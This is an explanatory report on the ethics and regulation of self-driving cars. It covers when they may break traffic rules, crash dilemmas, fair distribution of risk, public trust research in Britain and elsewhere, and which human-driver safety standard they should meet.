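### When a car may break a rule

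For *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues asked people in Britain how a self-driving city bus should behave. They recruited mainly through Facebook in late 2022 and analysed 1,502 responses. Respondents rated thirty statements from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement).

One statement was that the bus should not break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist travelling at 14 mph, and agreement averaged 7.68. Another was that it should break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by swerving across the same lines to miss a pedestrian, and agreement averaged 7.32. On average, respondents would let the bus break the rules for safety but not to save time. The cyclist in the first example is slightly too fast for an existing exception in British law. The Highway Code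 lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear, so lawmakers have in effect decided how slow a cyclist must be to justify the risk.

Respondents were less supportive of assertive driving. Their agreement averaged only 3.39 with the statement that a delayed bus could take more risks to catch up, such as pulling out into a smaller gap. Reed and his colleagues also held two workshops in London with a total of fifteen people. Both groups disliked the idea of a bus taking risks to keep to a timetable, but some participants pointed out that a bus that never edged out would never get through a busy junction. One expected a bus to drive more assertively in London than in the countryside.

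Survey respondents and workshop participants differed about emergencies. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let an emergency vehicle pass, but most participants in the one workshop that discussed this did not want the bus to move into a crossing on a red light for an ambulance. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the scenarios differently. Bus passengers may also be standing, which makes sudden manoeuvres more dangerous than in a car. These averages are therefore a poor basis for setting a driverless taxi's software, though they show that many people find both "always obey the law" and "do whatever is safest" too simple.

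An expert group appointed by the European Commission treats traffic rules as a means to safety, so that safety may sometimes require breaking one (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The group describes three remedies: lawmakers can change the rule, the car can pass the decision to a person, or the car can break the rule if it can explain why and a court can judge the explanation afterwards. A person should receive the decision only with enough time and information to make it responsibly. The group does not accept comfort or efficiency as a reason to break a rule. A specialist interviewed by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) similarly said that only the need to avoid a collision justifies an automated car in breaking the law.

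Many obstructions threaten nobody, so under such a strict rule a car could wait all day behind an abandoned lorry because it has no collision to avoid. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Allowed to Break the Law* that self-driving cars need human-like discretion in mixed traffic, and that using it may take them outside the formal rules. Where a situation is common enough to describe, changing the traffic rule seems better. The law can then state the exception and its conditions, such as a stationary obstruction and a given length of clear road, so that cyclists and oncoming drivers know what to expect.

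### Crashes the car cannot avoid

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars long concentrated on a much rarer problem, an unavoidable crash in which the car's path determines whom it hits. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States with 182 to 451 participants each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save a single pedestrian.

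In another survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. People approved of self-sacrificing cars and were glad for others to have them, but did not want to buy one. The researchers call this a social dilemma because each buyer has a reason to choose the protective car, although most agree that everyone would be safer if nobody did. A law could remove the choice, but in the last survey the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers warned that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off a safer technology. They also expected that attitudes to such a new issue might change, and their participants were predicting whether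 they would buy a product that was not yet for sale.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through an online game. Each scene showed a crash with two possible outcomes, and players clicked on the one they preferred. The scenes varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, their social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers compared choices across scenes to estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also had a weaker preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

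The large number of clicks makes these estimates precise, but the players chose to visit the site, so they may not be representative. The researchers also sorted 130 countries into three clusters with substantially different preferences, so a car that followed public opinion would need different rules about whom to harm in different countries.

Critics cited by Suryana and colleagues object that real cars will seldom face such stark choices. Real cars also have to act under uncertainty, which Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge their scenarios left out. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule in advance, however rare the cases are. This is not very convincing if the software can never know that one path will kill three people and another path one. Their stronger reply is that even when harm is only possible, a car has to divide the risk of it among the people on the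 road, as it does whenever it overtakes a cyclist. But that gives researchers a reason to study passing distances and speeds directly. Some have begun to look at smaller decisions. Shipman (2025) describes a study at North Carolina State University that used low-stakes traffic scenes.

### Fair shares of risk

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, wrote twenty rules. It would license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. Under the rules, developers must try to prevent dilemmas by making cars drive defensively and, if necessary, limiting where they operate. If danger is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to a person.

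Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids setting one victim off against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable under the rule, but people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. The Commission also held that no programmed choice between one life and another can be beyond ethical question. A court can excuse a driver's desperate act after hearing the circumstances, but a programmer has to write a general rule beforehand.

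Awad and colleagues point out that Rule 9 clashes with their players' strong wish to spare the young, and warn of a backlash when a car first kills a child in such a situation. The Commission's position is still better. The players who favoured children also favoured executives over homeless people, and popularity alone gives no reason to adopt the first preference and reject the second. Barring the use of all personal features also keeps companies from ranking the people their cars might hit.

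Since Rule 9 covers only unavoidable accidents, it doesn't prevent a car from slowing down near a school. The European expert group goes further and recommends that cars take extra care around people whom traffic already harms more than their share. To find them, researchers would compare two proportions:

harm ratio = share of deaths and injuries ÷ share of time spent on the road

If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours people spend on the road and 15% of the deaths, their ratio would be 3. Regulators could then require companies to show how their cars lower this ratio, for example by slowing near cyclists or leaving them more space. The group's two main conditions are that the cars must reliably recognise the people concerned and that the change must not raise the total harm to any other group above its present level. Britain's draft safety principles contain a related rule against disproportionate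 risk to any group.

In the invented forecast above, the wide pass cuts injuries to cyclists from eight to two but adds two among passengers and two among people in oncoming cars. The expert group could accept it only if those four added injuries were no more than human drivers already cause in the same situation. Otherwise the car would have to wait for a longer view of the road. The choice of measure also matters, because cyclists are slower and spend more time on the road per mile than motorists. A ratio based on time therefore makes cycling look safer than one based on distance.

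The group treats dilemmas as the extreme end of this everyday risk management. It would accept the outcome of an unavoidable crash if the car had followed the principles throughout the lead-up and no reasonable earlier action could have prevented the crash. Investigators would therefore focus on the car's speed and position ten seconds before the crash, which engineers can do more about than its last swerve.

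### The maker, the owner, the regulator and the public

The company that makes the software knows it best and can change a setting across a fleet in days. If its cars pass cyclists too closely on one street, its engineers can see this in the recordings before anyone else. But its customers are the passengers, not the cyclists. A quicker trip pleases the passenger and frees the car for the next fare, while the extra risk to cyclists costs the company money only if it leads to a crash, a claim or a scandal. Participants in Reed's workshops cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a reason to distrust carmakers. One wanted a legal framework "set by society and not by the manufacturers of the vehicle".

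Owners or passengers could choose the settings instead. This would respect their freedom to decide how they travel, and one expert Suryana and colleagues interviewed wanted cars to take account of whether a passenger would rather overtake or hang back. The social dilemma is the best argument against it, since buyers would tend to protect themselves at other people's expense. The case is weaker still for driverless taxis, because passengers don't own the car and are aboard for perhaps twenty minutes, so the fleet operator would in practice choose the settings.

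A regulator can bind every company at once, so no firm loses customers by leaving cyclists more room. Common rules also make cars easier to predict. *How robots can rule roads* (Flinders University, 2021) proposes making an international body, such as the United Nations' road safety forum, and national agencies responsible for a shared ethical framework. The usual argument against regulation is the drop from 59 to 21 in the American survey, but participants were rejecting a law under which they might be killed to save others, which is weak evidence of how they would react to a minimum passing distance. A more serious objection is that officials depend on companies for data and often hear from some groups more than others. The German commission's fourteen members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of the country's largest motoring club, but nobody from an organisation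 of cyclists or pedestrians.

Public deliberation could bring those people in. Reed and colleagues want communities to help shape "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of how society expects a vehicle to behave. A government agency would oversee and update these functions. This would help to meet the criterion of consent, and residents know things about their streets that engineers do not. But in Reed's workshops, nine of the people who had agreed to come stayed away, and those who came disagreed about whether a bus should treat everyone alike or take account of frailty. They wanted fewer deaths on the road but could not say how many fewer would be enough. A group like this can explain what it cares about but cannot be expected to produce a planner's weights.

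It can, however, settle priorities, such as whether a cyclist's safety comes before half a minute of a passenger's time. A regulator can turn these priorities into minimum standards, such as a passing distance and a length of clear road that a car must see before it crosses the centre line. Inspectors can measure both from outside the car, even if the software contains no weights they could read. Companies could exceed the minimum. Passengers could choose whatever mainly affects themselves, such as a faster route, but could not ask the car to pass a cyclist more closely to save time.

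## What do people ask for before they trust a driverless car?

Minimum standards reassure only people who have some reason to believe the cars meet them. Trust is a person's attitude towards a car or the company that runs it, while trustworthiness depends on how the car and the company perform. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A passenger trusts a driverless taxi too much if they rely on it to recognise a flooded street and it cannot. Someone who turns down a well-proven driverless taxi and accepts a lift from an exhausted friend may trust the taxi too little.

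Calibrated trust also has to vary with the situation, a quality Lee and See called specificity. A resident may have good reason to trust a fleet on dry city streets but none to trust it in snow.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2013 talk that people should aim to trust only those who deserve it, rather than simply to trust more. She suggested judging who deserves trust by their competence, honesty and reliability. A rise in polled trust in driverless taxis isn't necessarily progress, because an advertising campaign can raise trust without changing the cars, and a recall can lower it while making them safer. It is more useful to know what evidence people want, and whether that evidence would help them distinguish a good fleet from a bad one.

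### Six workshops in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish the principles it will use to judge whether a car can drive itself safely. Self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on what the public takes those words to mean. The 84 participants came from Leicester (a large city), Stirling (a small city) and the area around Acle (a Norfolk village). The 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers met separately.

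Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, and sorted two sets of cards, the first describing driving scenarios and the second describing kinds of safety evidence. They rarely accepted that circumstances excused the driver in a road incident, and thought a "careful and competent" driver would have avoided it. The facilitators had already explained that "careful and competent" describes a high standard, which may have encouraged strict judgments.

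That explanation also affected support for the standard. Before the workshops, 33 of 87 survey respondents considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars, and afterwards 61 of 84 did. Several participants had first taken the phrase to mean average driving, which most of them found unacceptable. A graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average helped persuade them. The rise therefore shows support for the phrase as the facilitators explained it, and people who read it in a news report may understand it differently.

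Participants described good driving as behaviour such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and matching speed to the conditions. They rarely thought of casualty rates unprompted. When they saw British figures for deaths and serious injuries, most interpreted them in line with what they already believed, though some rural non-drivers changed their minds. Those who thought well of British drivers found the numbers small for the amount of driving, and those who did not found them high. Most drivers in all three places believed that most motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did.

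### Hazards, weather and local roads

Participants' expectations of what a car should handle depended on the roads they knew. Leicester drivers mentioned potholes and other people's body language. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted a car to drive safely at night and in snow, brake in good time and join a roundabout without hesitating. Rural drivers added fog, horses, farm machinery, wild animals and reversing on single-track lanes. They also asked what a car would do if it lost its data connection, and wanted clear rules about who keeps its sensors clean.

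Some of these conditions go beyond what people ask of human drivers. Leicester non-drivers thought a driverless car should respond correctly to a partly hidden road sign, and that cars should share information about roadworks. Maps and fleet-wide updates make both expectations reasonable, but sharing helps only after one car has recognised the roadworks correctly.

The groups also made conflicting demands. Rural drivers wanted a car to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to frustrate other motorists by being overcautious. Rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code strictly, except to avoid an accident. A car cannot satisfy both groups if it has to break the Code's rules on road markings to pass a parked lorry, and more testing would not settle which group is right.

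Rural drivers saw deciding to stay at home in bad conditions as part of a human driver's competence. The equivalent for a driverless car is recognising when conditions are outside its operational design domain. Participants readily understood this term when the facilitators introduced it, and some wanted to know before any launch whether the cars could handle local streets. One group of rural drivers particularly liked a card that offered evidence from the area where the cars would run.

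In national surveys, people set similar conditions. In an online poll of 1,000 British adults in October 2025, YouGov found that 22% would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, 12% in any weather and 59% in no situation. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports a survey by the insurer Allianz in which 74% of British respondents worried that self-driving cars may not be safe in unpredictable situations. The figure was between 67% and 71% in six other European countries.

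People can misjudge which driving conditions are hard for a driverless car. IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026) reports that 1,038 Dutch drivers had more confidence in self-driving on highways than in busy cities. Yet California restricted Waymo's service on freeways and left its city service running. The survey covered self-driving cars in general, so California's decision does not directly contradict it, but the contrast is a reason to ask for evidence about each kind of road instead of assuming that a simple-looking one is safe.

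### Whose evidence people would believe

In the survey after the British workshops, participants chose the kind of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe.

| Kind of evidence | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as collisions, injuries and deaths | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
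| Performance in rare or difficult scenarios | 8 |
| Clear explanation of how the system handles risk | 6 |
| Personal or public experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Participants preferred independent certification because a company that profits from putting its cars on the road should not decide whether they are ready. Leicester non-drivers said they would trust the transport department or the agency that runs driving tests, but distrusted information from the car companies. One rural non-driver said that "you have to have someone else authorising". This suspicion extended to some outside sources. Another participant would want to know what a magazine had received in return for its praise.

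Participants liked evidence of outcomes in real traffic, and some in Leicester mentioned services already running in San Francisco. But both Leicester groups thought that a low collision count alone does not show careful driving, since a car can arrive safely after breaking several rules. Participants also wanted video of difficult situations. Rural non-drivers asked for footage from sources other than the operator, a sensible precaution because whoever selects the clips can leave out failures.

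The options in the table overlap, because most of the rows other than certification list things a certifier could examine. People who choose certification are mainly choosing who should read the evidence for them, which is a form of delegation. This makes sense for anyone without the time or training to check test records. But a certificate is worth little if the certifier sees only what the company selects, or has no power to refuse certification.

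Participants said they trusted the department that commissioned the workshops, among other bodies, but they may have overstated that trust a little out of politeness. Politeness is a less likely explanation for their distrust of companies, which many of them raised without prompting.

Participants also wanted checks to continue after approval. One Leicester driver expected companies to win customers with an excellent service at first and then let it decline. Rural non-drivers wanted public monitoring, with a review of the whole system whenever a fault was found. Stirling non-drivers asked for continuing data on incidents and malfunctions. Continued checks also have a technical purpose, because a software update can change how an entire fleet drives after the cars have passed inspection.

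Some participants expected to ask for less proof as driverless cars became familiar, as people do with aircraft. Familiarity can lead people to ask for less evidence even if the evidence hasn't improved, which is a good argument for a permanent duty to report results.

### What earlier dialogues add

The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) covers a larger exercise in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton. In 2022, 177 people took part in a three-week programme that included a ride in a trial vehicle, as did 64 more from groups such as teenagers, older people and disabled people. At the start, fewer than one in ten participants opposed the idea of self-driving vehicles in their area. Participants were more optimistic about technology than the other people the researchers surveyed, so the wider public may have been less welcoming.

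Participants asked for driverless vehicles to be introduced gradually, with strong regulation from early on and new liability laws. Those in the town and the countryside thought the vehicles would suit cities better, while those in Manchester thought they would suit towns and the countryside. The researchers concluded that people found it hard to imagine the vehicles on their own roads and needed concrete examples.

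The high percentage of collisions involving human error impressed participants more than any other information. After hearing this figure, they trusted self-driving vehicles more and broadly took for granted that the vehicles could improve safety. The figure does not establish this, because it does not measure how well any particular car drives, and a machine that never drinks or gets tired can still make mistakes that few people would make, such as failing to recognise smoke.

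Criticism of human drivers does not always make people more favourable to driverless cars. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a nationally representative American survey. People who worried more about dangerous driving in their area judged AI driving slightly more favourably compared with human driving. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their opinion of AI driving, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

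Chng, Kong and colleagues' *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* reports on day-long dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities. The dialogues took place in eight countries in 2019, according to TUMCREATE's *Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility*. In every city, participants trusted national governments most to lead the introduction of driverless vehicles. Missions Publiques' *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles* says that the organisers kept experts out of the debates, so this preference did not come from a specialist persuading participants in the room.

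Trust fell as the level of automation rose. Chng and colleagues suspect that presenting automation as a series of steps makes each higher level sound harder and more dangerous. But a Level 4 taxi on a few familiar streets may have an easier task than a Level 3 car on many kinds of road. If they are right, some of the distrust came from how the organisers explained the cars.

### What national surveys measure

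National surveys complement workshops, which are too small to show how common an opinion is. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports one of the newest. AAA, the American motoring federation, surveys drivers every year. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives the 2025 results, and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the sample. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reproduces YouGov's comparison of eight countries, and Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* describes a study by the car-services company Cox Automotive.

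| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| AAA, 2025 | 888 US adults | Trust in riding in a self-driving vehicle, and fear of it | 13% would trust it and about 60% were afraid |
| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,000 British adults | Trust in driverless taxis | 79% trusted them not very much or not at all |
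| YouGov, 2026 | People in eight countries | Comfort riding in a self-driving car | Uncomfortable: 73% in Britain, 63% in the US, 44% in Singapore |
| Cox Automotive, 2026 | Americans | Openness to using robotaxis | 55% open to it |

These questions measure different things. A person can be open to using a robotaxi someday and still feel uncomfortable about riding in one tomorrow. The survey results differ even on past use, with 18% of Cox's respondents saying they had used a robotaxi and 5% of Pew's saying they had ridden in a driverless car. New services may explain part of the gap, and differences in sampling and in how people understood the question may explain more.

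It is safer to follow one survey over time. The AAA Foundation's research brief *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses an annual sample designed to represent the US population, restricted to licensed drivers who knew something about vehicle automation. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell over the period, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. Malfunction was the most frequent concern at every level of automation.

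Yet Waymo's weekly rides have grown about tenfold since May 2024. A small minority in a few cities can fill every car while the country as a whole remains uneasy, so national attitudes are a poor guide to how many people will ride. Hypothetical choices are a poor guide too, because 85% in YouGov's British poll said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same, which is rarely the case in practice.

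Surveys support the workshops' demand for outside checks, though some of the support comes from interested parties. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81% of Americans in its poll were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Of all respondents, 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, and 74% wanted makers to disclose the conditions in which their cars can operate safely and to keep the cars within those conditions. The group campaigns for such rules, and people readily agree to a safeguard when a pollster offers one, so the exact percentages are weaker evidence than the similar demands that arose in the workshops.

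Other objections concern jobs and inequality, which certifying a car as safe would not address. According to Auto Express, more than 60% of Britons expect driverless vehicles to harm employment. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,631 American responses in which about 85% expected job losses. People with more education and income were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect the technology to worsen inequality.

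### After a first ride and after a crash

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders in the Cox survey said their view had improved. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ride. People who already liked the idea were probably more likely to try it, and Cox relied on riders' memories of what they used to think. Pew's 40% also comes from a small group, since only 5% of its sample, about 250 people, had ridden in a driverless car.

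Trust that rises after a ride may still not match how safe the car is. A passenger can learn whether the car brakes smoothly or hesitates at junctions, but almost nothing about the risk of rare crashes. Suppose one fleet has a serious crash every million miles and another has one every 100,000 miles. A customer who takes a hundred five-mile trips has about a 0.05% chance of being in a serious crash with the first fleet and about a 0.5% chance with the second. More than 99% of such customers would finish their trips without a serious crash in either fleet, so they could not tell from their own rides that one was ten times as dangerous.

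Fear can also rise quickly. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later, the share had risen to 73%, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

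A single death revealed little about the crash rate of driverless cars in general, and even less about cars running other companies' software. People who concluded that every such car was dangerous went beyond the evidence. But federal investigators also criticised state and federal officials for their hands-off approach to road testing, so anyone who had assumed that an authority was checking the cars had reason to question that. People also have grounds to doubt a company's honesty, as well as its engineering, if it withholds facts from regulators after a crash, as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did in 2023.

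### People who never ordered the ride

Unlike passengers, pedestrians cannot opt out of driverless cars, because they have to share the street with them. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, an undated American poll, 66% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, against 26% in a city without them. These answers describe feelings about an imagined city, and some pedestrians may feel differently. Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists may have more to gain from a change because human drivers already put them at risk.

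The Belfer Center's conditions for public trust include being able to recognise a driverless car. Stirling non-drivers wanted this too, but they did not want markings so striking that other road users would stare. Recognising the car helps people at a crossing because they then know not to look for eye contact with a driver. But it does not mean they consent to the risk, since people who dislike the risk still have to cross the road.

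Pedestrians do not individually consent to the risks from human drivers either. One justification for imposing those risks is that most adults both drive and walk, so they impose on others roughly the risks they accept themselves. Another is that the state tests drivers, requires insurance and removes dangerous drivers from the road. The first justification never covered people who do not drive, and it is weak for driverless taxis because many residents will share the streets with them and never use one. The case for allowing these taxis therefore depends largely on the second. A public body's permission can reasonably replace individual consent only if non-users have a say in the decision, injured people can obtain compensation, and the body can withdraw permission if evidence shows that the cars are unsafe.

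### Reasonable conditions or bias against machines?

In nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked machines making moral decisions, even when the results were good (*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, 2018). This dislike was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. It weakened when the machine only gave advice or seemed more expert, but it was hard to remove.

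Rafe and Das review research that finds similar resistance on safety. In experiments by Liu and colleagues in 2020, people accepted automated driving only if it was much safer than human driving. Shariff and colleagues in 2021 attributed such demands partly to people's greater outrage when a machine causes harm than when a person does. Vanity also contributes. Most people in a 2019 study by Nees rated themselves above-average drivers, so a promise that the car will be safer than the average driver does not impress them.

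However, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. One Leicester driver was already happy to ride in an automated vehicle because they considered a computer far more intelligent than a human. People's attitudes seem to depend on the task, and bad outcomes in driving are much worse than a poor numerical estimate.

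Part of the aversion Bigman and Gray found may reflect a reasonable concern about responsibility. A machine that injures someone cannot feel remorse or go to prison, so people may want to know who will answer for the harm it causes before they let it decide. A law that makes a company responsible for the machine's actions would address this concern without changing the machine.

One way to separate bias from reasonable caution is to ask whether people would demand the same of a human driver in a comparable position. Human drivers already face a form of independent certification, because an examiner decides whether they pass the driving test. They also face checks after approval, because they can lose their licence. They do not have to show that they can drive safely on local roads, since a driver who passes the test in Norfolk may drive in London. But people usually adapt what they have learned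 to unfamiliar streets, and a trained network may not, which gives a reason for demanding local evidence from the machine.

Some rural drivers expected automated vehicles to "make no mistakes". That expectation fails the test, and the drivers themselves acknowledged that mixed traffic cannot be free of risk. A Leicester non-driver pointed out that people are somewhat lenient with human drivers after an accident, and argued that automated cars deserve the same chance. The comparison is limited because a software fault may affect a whole fleet, which justifies a quicker suspension after a serious failure.

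In Britain, 59% of people would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any situation. They do not have to justify this, because it concerns their own journeys. If they wanted to stop other people from riding, they would need reasons that those people could examine, such as a poor record in heavy rain or a company's refusal to release its crash data.

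## How safe must a driverless car be, and compared with whom?

Judging whether a driverless car's safety record is poor requires a standard. Zero crashes is too much to ask of any vehicle that shares the road with people, so most proposals compare the car with human drivers. But human drivers range from sober driving instructors to drunk speeders, and the required level of safety depends heavily on which of them the car has to match.

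The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked for views on three safety standards for driverless cars before publishing their joint report on automated vehicles in 2022. A car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Of 89 responses, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. The other 38 wanted a variation or something different.

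Engineers use two more standards. A positive risk balance means automated driving causes fewer deaths and injuries overall than human driving. Absence of unreasonable risk means society would accept any hazard that remains. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that assessors usually apply the first to a system's total results and the second to single events or hazards.

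| Standard | What assessors examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | The car's crash rate against that of all human drivers | A car that drives worse than a sober, attentive person |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | The car's behaviour or results against those of a skilled, attentive and unimpaired driver | Mistakes that no person would make, if the tests cover only human ones |
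| No crash through the car's own fault | Who caused each crash | A car that fails to allow for other people's mistakes |
| Positive risk balance | Total deaths and injuries | Extra harm to one group, offset by gains for another |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Each known hazard | Hazards that nobody foresaw |

The standard based on fault leaves out much of good driving, even though it looks strict. A car that keeps its speed through a green light while another driver runs the red may not be at fault for the crash, though a careful driver might have seen the other vehicle coming and slowed down. One of its supporters, the trade association ITS United Kingdom, thought it more practical than the careful and competent standard, whose meaning a court would probably have to examine in detail.

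A positive risk balance is close to the average-driver standard, but total harm also depends on distance. A fleet that crashes 20% less per mile but adds 30% to the miles driven causes 4% more crashes, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. This matters for taxis that drive many of their miles empty.

Absence of unreasonable risk has the opposite weakness, because assessors can apply it to a single hazard but may disagree about what is reasonable. Some respondents to a British call for evidence called this standard too vague to apply, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which summarises 80 responses. British carmakers had asked the Law Commissions to combine the two engineering standards by requiring a positive risk balance "while avoiding unreasonable risks".

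### Beating the average

A small group of drivers can make the average a low bar. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people drive a tenth of all miles while drunk, distracted or speeding, and crash ten times per million of those miles. On the remaining nine-tenths they crash once per million miles. The average is then

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 crashes per million miles,

and the risky tenth of the driving produces 53% of the crashes.

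A driverless car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles is 21% safer than this average, but it crashes 50% more often than the sober, attentive drivers who drive most of the miles. To match them, it would have to crash 47% less often than the average.

Whether such a car reduces crashes depends on whose driving it replaces. If a share *s* of the replaced miles was risky, the people driving them crashed 1 + 9*s* times per million miles, so the car reduces crashes only if *s* is above 5.6%. It would prevent many crashes if it replaced people driving home from bars at midnight, but it might increase crashes on the morning commute, when more drivers are sober.

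The Law Commissions received several suggestions for a fairer comparison. Insurers proposed comparing driverless cars with the safest cars on sale, with the most advanced driver assistance switched on. Others wanted automated buses compared with ordinary buses, and automated motorway driving with ordinary motorway driving, because bus travel and motorway driving are safer than road traffic as a whole. The Commissions noted that a regulator could leave out the harm caused by drivers who were drunk, drugged, disqualified or unlicensed. That would bring the benchmark nearer to the careful driver without requiring a definition of careful driving, though it would still include people who were speeding or looking at their phones.

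### Britain's choice of the careful driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made careful and competent driving the minimum, which ruled out the average driver as the standard. It also requires the government's safety principles to aim for better road safety in Great Britain than there would be without driverless cars. Ministers could therefore require the cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, or safer. The Department for Transport proposed the first option, the lowest level the Act allows, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which accompanied the summary of responses of the same title.

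The department argued that the careful and competent standard already exceeds average driving, because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted. It found no agreed definition of a higher standard, and many of the behaviours that respondents listed for one were the same as those they listed for careful and competent driving. The United Nations' regulation on automated driving systems, still a draft when the consultation opened in June 2026, also requires safety at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful driver. The department feared that extra British requirements would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they might bring.

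Some respondents to the Department for Transport thought the "careful and competent" standard too low for a machine that never tires and can sense more than a person. Others replied that a stricter standard would raise costs, keep small companies out and perhaps produce cars so cautious that they annoyed everyone else. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Because people choose whether to answer a government consultation, respondents are not a representative sample of the public, and the figures mainly show that there is real disagreement.

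The department's argument about delay holds only if cars that meet the standard reduce harm. It relied largely on Waymo's record in the United States as evidence that they would, and acknowledged that other companies' cars, or any cars in Britain, might do less well.

It also had to decide how an official would recognise careful driving. The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Department for Transport expects that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the whole fleet will be as safe as those drivers. For cars that steer themselves on motorways, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

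But good behaviour in a test does not guarantee few crashes afterwards. Respondents cited a study in which new British drivers became significantly safer in the months after they passed their driving test, so they still had something to learn that the test did not measure. A driverless car that passes a test of behaviour may also have gaps that the test does not detect, perhaps including some that no learner driver would have.

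### The dispute over a numerical target

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard instead, such as causing a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest given percentage of them. Consultees had earlier given the Law Commissions figures ranging from 5% to 75%. Bryan Reimer of MIT proposed starting at 5 to 10% better than human drivers and raising the requirement as the technology improved. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road, arguing that the industry had promised a big reduction and should deliver it.

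The Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety standard for its draft. Officials have to authorise a car before it has driven far in Britain, and small trials cannot produce enough data to show with statistical significance whether it meets such a standard. Crash rates also differ between types of road, official statistics do not include every collision, and some police forces have had problems recording those that are included.

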